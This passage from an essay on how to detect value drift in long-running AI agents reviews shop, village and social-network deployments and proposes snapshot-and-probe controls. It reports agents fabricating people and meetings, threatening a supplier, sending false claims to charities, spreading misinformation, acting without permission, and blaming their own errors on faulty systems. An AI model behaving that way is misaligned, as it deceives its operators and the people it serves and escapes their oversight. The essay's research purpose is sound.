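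The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the months up to December. Claudius moved to Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5, with revised instructions, a customer database and better search tools. It also began working with a manager agent called Seymour Cash and an agent that made merchandise, and it opened machines in New York and London. The business improved. In June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. His comment is an impression of business performance and doesn't show whether the agent's values changed.

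AI Village gave agents a wider range of work. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* describes 19 models that pursued 16 goals, such as raising money for charity and selling merchandise, between April and December. Each agent had its own computer and lasting memory, and they shared a group chat. The project grew from four agents working two hours a day to about ten working four or five hours a day.

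At first, people could join the chat. After closing it to them, the organizers intervened mainly to set goals and help stuck agents, but they also changed the agents' guidance after incidents such as false claims in emails to charities. Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that the project later had 27 agents running eight hours a day, and likens it to a field site.

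*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) collected the visible history of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, from its launch to February 8, 2026. The data contained 1.8 million comments and 290,251 posts by 38,830 authors. The number of agents active each day rose from 19 to more than 23,000. Most of the later participants were therefore not there at the start, so a change in the average post could reflect who had joined rather than changes in individual agents.

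The posts also don't reveal an agent's notes or instructions, and a person may have written some of the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a security report whose title describes Moltbook as a network "Any Human Can Control". If two connected agents come to write alike, one may have influenced the other, or they may have connected because they were already similar. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) cites earlier work showing that observational data generally can't separate these explanations.

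OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, used internally, that can work on its own for very long periods. The company paused internal access after the model acted without permission in several cases, and later restored limited access. OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training the model to remember them helped it stay aligned for longer. The company gives no figures for either effect, and doesn't state how many agents it ran or how their memory worked. It added a new monitoring system before restoring access, so the better record since then doesn't show how much the training helped.

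### How the deployments compare with an experiment

| Deployment | No-drift reference | Replicate runs | Fixed tests over time | Stable model version | Complete logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench, both versions | No | Five per model | No, only business results | One named model per run | Excerpts published |
| Project Vend, first month | No | No | No | One named model | Excerpts published |
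| Project Vend, later months | No | No | No | No | Excerpts and profits published |
| AI Village | No | A few goals repeated in side experiments | No, the goals change | One named model per agent, but the group changed | Chat, reasoning and memory public |
| Moltbook | No | No | No | Unknown | Posts and comments only |
| OpenAI's internal model | None reported | None reported | Tests based on past incidents | No, OpenAI retrained it | Not public |

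None of these projects ran a fresh copy of an agent alongside the long-running one for comparison. The nearest thing to a controlled comparison in AI Village was a contest to play as many games as possible, which was repeated without the group chat. Agents that could read each other's messages had copied the most successful choices, while those that couldn't stayed with the first game they found. This is evidence that the chat influenced the agents, but not that their memories did.

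Missing replicates matter most when the outcomes look dramatic. The Decoder's *Four AI models ran radio stations for six months* reports that Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok each started with the same prompt and $20, and that their stations developed entirely different personalities. Each model ran only one station, so the effect of the model can't be separated from chance, and two Claude stations might have differed just as much.

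### Three episodes and their rival explanations

On March 31, 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service, and later claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the family in *The Simpsons*. The next morning, it offered to deliver products while wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place. According to the notes, the team said someone had modified Claudius to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. Claudius then returned to normal.

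Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. Several explanations are plausible:

- **Context failure.** One invented person entered the context, and the model built further text on the mistake.
- **Role-play.** The instructions called Claudius the owner of a business with a home office, which suggests a human character. They also stated that it was a digital agent, so this can't be the whole explanation.
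- **User pressure.** Employees challenged its claims, and each challenge called for another explanation.
- **A confusing situation.** Claudius was talking to people through Slack, although its instructions had told it that it was using email.

Weeks of notes may also have made the agent more likely to write like a person. The experimenters could have tested this by sending the same messages to copies of the agent, some with its notes from March 30 and some with its notes from the first day. Changing the date in half the tests would have shown whether April 1 mattered. Even if the notes were responsible, the confusion lasted only about a day, so the episode on its own does not meet the definition of value drift.

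An employee questioned why Claudius offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its resolution may have slowly weakened, but it may instead have failed to save the decision or look it up, or have agreed with each person in turn without ever adopting a new policy.

In the later phase, discounts fell by about 80% after the manager agent arrived, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the drop in discounts does not necessarily mean that Claudius had become more careful with money. The manager also approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The other changes make the cause of the drop hard to identify, and Anthropic adds that employees had grown tired of pressing for deals.

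Measuring drift in how an agent grants discounts requires counting requests as well as discounts. Suppose employees ask for 100 discounts in one month and receive 50, then ask for 20 in a later month and receive 10. The number of discounts has fallen by 80%, but the agent still grants half of the requests.

During a contest to sell merchandise, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept missing the buttons it tried to click. It recorded these misses in its memory as system faults and came to treat each new missed click as another one. It spent two weeks believing it was trapped and published a plea for help.

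Of the three episodes, this is the best candidate for drift through memory, since the belief lasted and the agent's notes suggest how it formed. But the model might have misread each missed click the same way without any notes. The plea may also be partly role-play, since stories about trapped AI systems are common. A false belief about a computer is also not a change in values, although it could lead to one if the agent stopped trying to do its job properly.

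Tekofsky asks whether a fresh Gemini would have developed the same pattern. The later success of Gemini 3 Pro doesn't settle this, because it was a different model with a different memory. Researchers could give the same task and computer to a fresh copy of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could also copy the original agent and replace its notes about faults with neutral ones. The other agents in the Village were not suitable controls, since some had begun to doubt their own computers after reading Gemini's complaints.

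All three episodes are well known because they are strange, so they can give a distorted picture of how agents usually behave. In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) relays anecdotes from a café run by another Andon Labs agent. The agent ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. The baristas set up a "Hall of Shame" shelf for its odd purchases but had no reason to display the sensible ones. The eggs also arrived in the first week of inventory, so they are not evidence that months of work changed the agent.

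### What an uncontrolled record can support

Tekofsky aptly calls the events in AI Village existence proofs, because one reliable log is enough to show that an agent can behave in a certain way. A dated log also shows when the behavior first appeared, though the agent might have done the same thing earlier if the situation had arisen.

These records are also a good source of hypotheses. For example, an agent blamed its own mistakes on its computer, a behavior few people writing a probe battery would have included. Experimenters can now test whether notes about faults make agents more likely to give up.

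Rates are much harder to estimate. The AI Village team searched 109,000 summaries of agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. That is about one case per 1,700 summaries, but it isn't the rate at which the agents deceived people. Many of the summaries probably concern moments when the agent had no reason to lie, and Tekofsky also found self-serving falsehoods with no stated intention. To calculate a useful rate, researchers would have to count the occasions on which an agent could have been dishonest.

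Gradual change is even harder to detect, because the people who report incidents change too. Suppose the supplier's agent faces 400 value conflicts a month and makes the wrong choice in 80 of them. At first, staff find its behavior novel and report one wrong choice in ten, which gives 8 reports. Later, the agent makes 100 wrong choices a month, but staff have lost interest and report one in twenty, so reports fall to 5 even though the agent has become worse. Something like this could have happened in Project Vend, where Anthropic noticed that its employees' efforts to find flaws in the setup had slowed.

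Operators also intervene when something goes wrong, which hides how the agent would have developed otherwise. The AI Village team removed OpenAI's o3 after it had repeatedly spread false information for months, so the remaining group could look more truthful even if no agent had changed. In Project Vend, the manager agent often chatted through the night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic largely stopped this with firmer prompts. Its later behavior is evidence that the prompts worked, but not that the habit would have faded without them.

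### Making a deployment informative

A company can learn about drift without running its shop as an experiment. The most useful step is to save the agent's complete state every day, including its notes, instructions, recent messages, tool settings and model name, because nobody can recover a state once the agent has overwritten it. Researchers can later use the saved states to investigate questions no one had thought of at the time, as long as the provider still offers the model.

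The next step is to use snapshot-then-probe to compare the working agent with a fresh copy at regular intervals. In AI Village, the start of each new goal would be a convenient time. Retired agents can return with their memories intact, so the team could also give the same task to a returning agent and to a new one built on the same model. If several pairs differed in the same way, the memories would be the likely cause.

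If the team put the supplier's 40 conflicts to one agent and its fresh copy every month, and collected five answers per conflict from each, nine months of tests would require only 3,600 answers. Each monthly difference would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the average of the nine differences would have a standard error of about 0.013, so an average gap of 0.05 between the agent and its fresh copies would be clearly detectable.

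Operators could make three further changes without disturbing the work much:

- **Record every opportunity.** A shop should log each request for a discount as well as each discount, and have someone grade a random sample of conversations instead of the memorable ones.
- **Change one thing at a time.** Anthropic could have introduced the manager in one city first and the new model in another. With only three cities, this would not have settled the cause, but it would have separated some of the changes that overlapped.
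- **Run several agents from the same starting point.** Separate agents in San Francisco, New York and London, each with the same day-0 notes and its own later memory, would give a first idea of how far such agents diverge. Their customers would differ, so the experimenters would still need to test all of them on the same conflicts.

Replaying old incidents is also useful, but one attempt is not enough. OpenAI rebuilt a small number of situations in which its model had misbehaved, to test the new safeguards. It warns that the model may not repeat the behavior, because of randomness and because the reconstruction is imperfect. If an unfixed agent misbehaved in 30% of replays, a single replay would look fine 70% of the time, but ten replays would all look fine only about 3% of the time. Researchers should replay the incident with the old version as often as with the new one, to check that the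 reconstructed situation can still produce the behavior.

Simulations make drift easier to study, because experimenters can start the same world several times. *Emergence World* (2026), a platform for simulating groups of agents over long periods, lists behavioral drift and influence between different models among its subjects. Each run of a world counts as one observation, however many agents it contains, so a claim about drift requires several runs.
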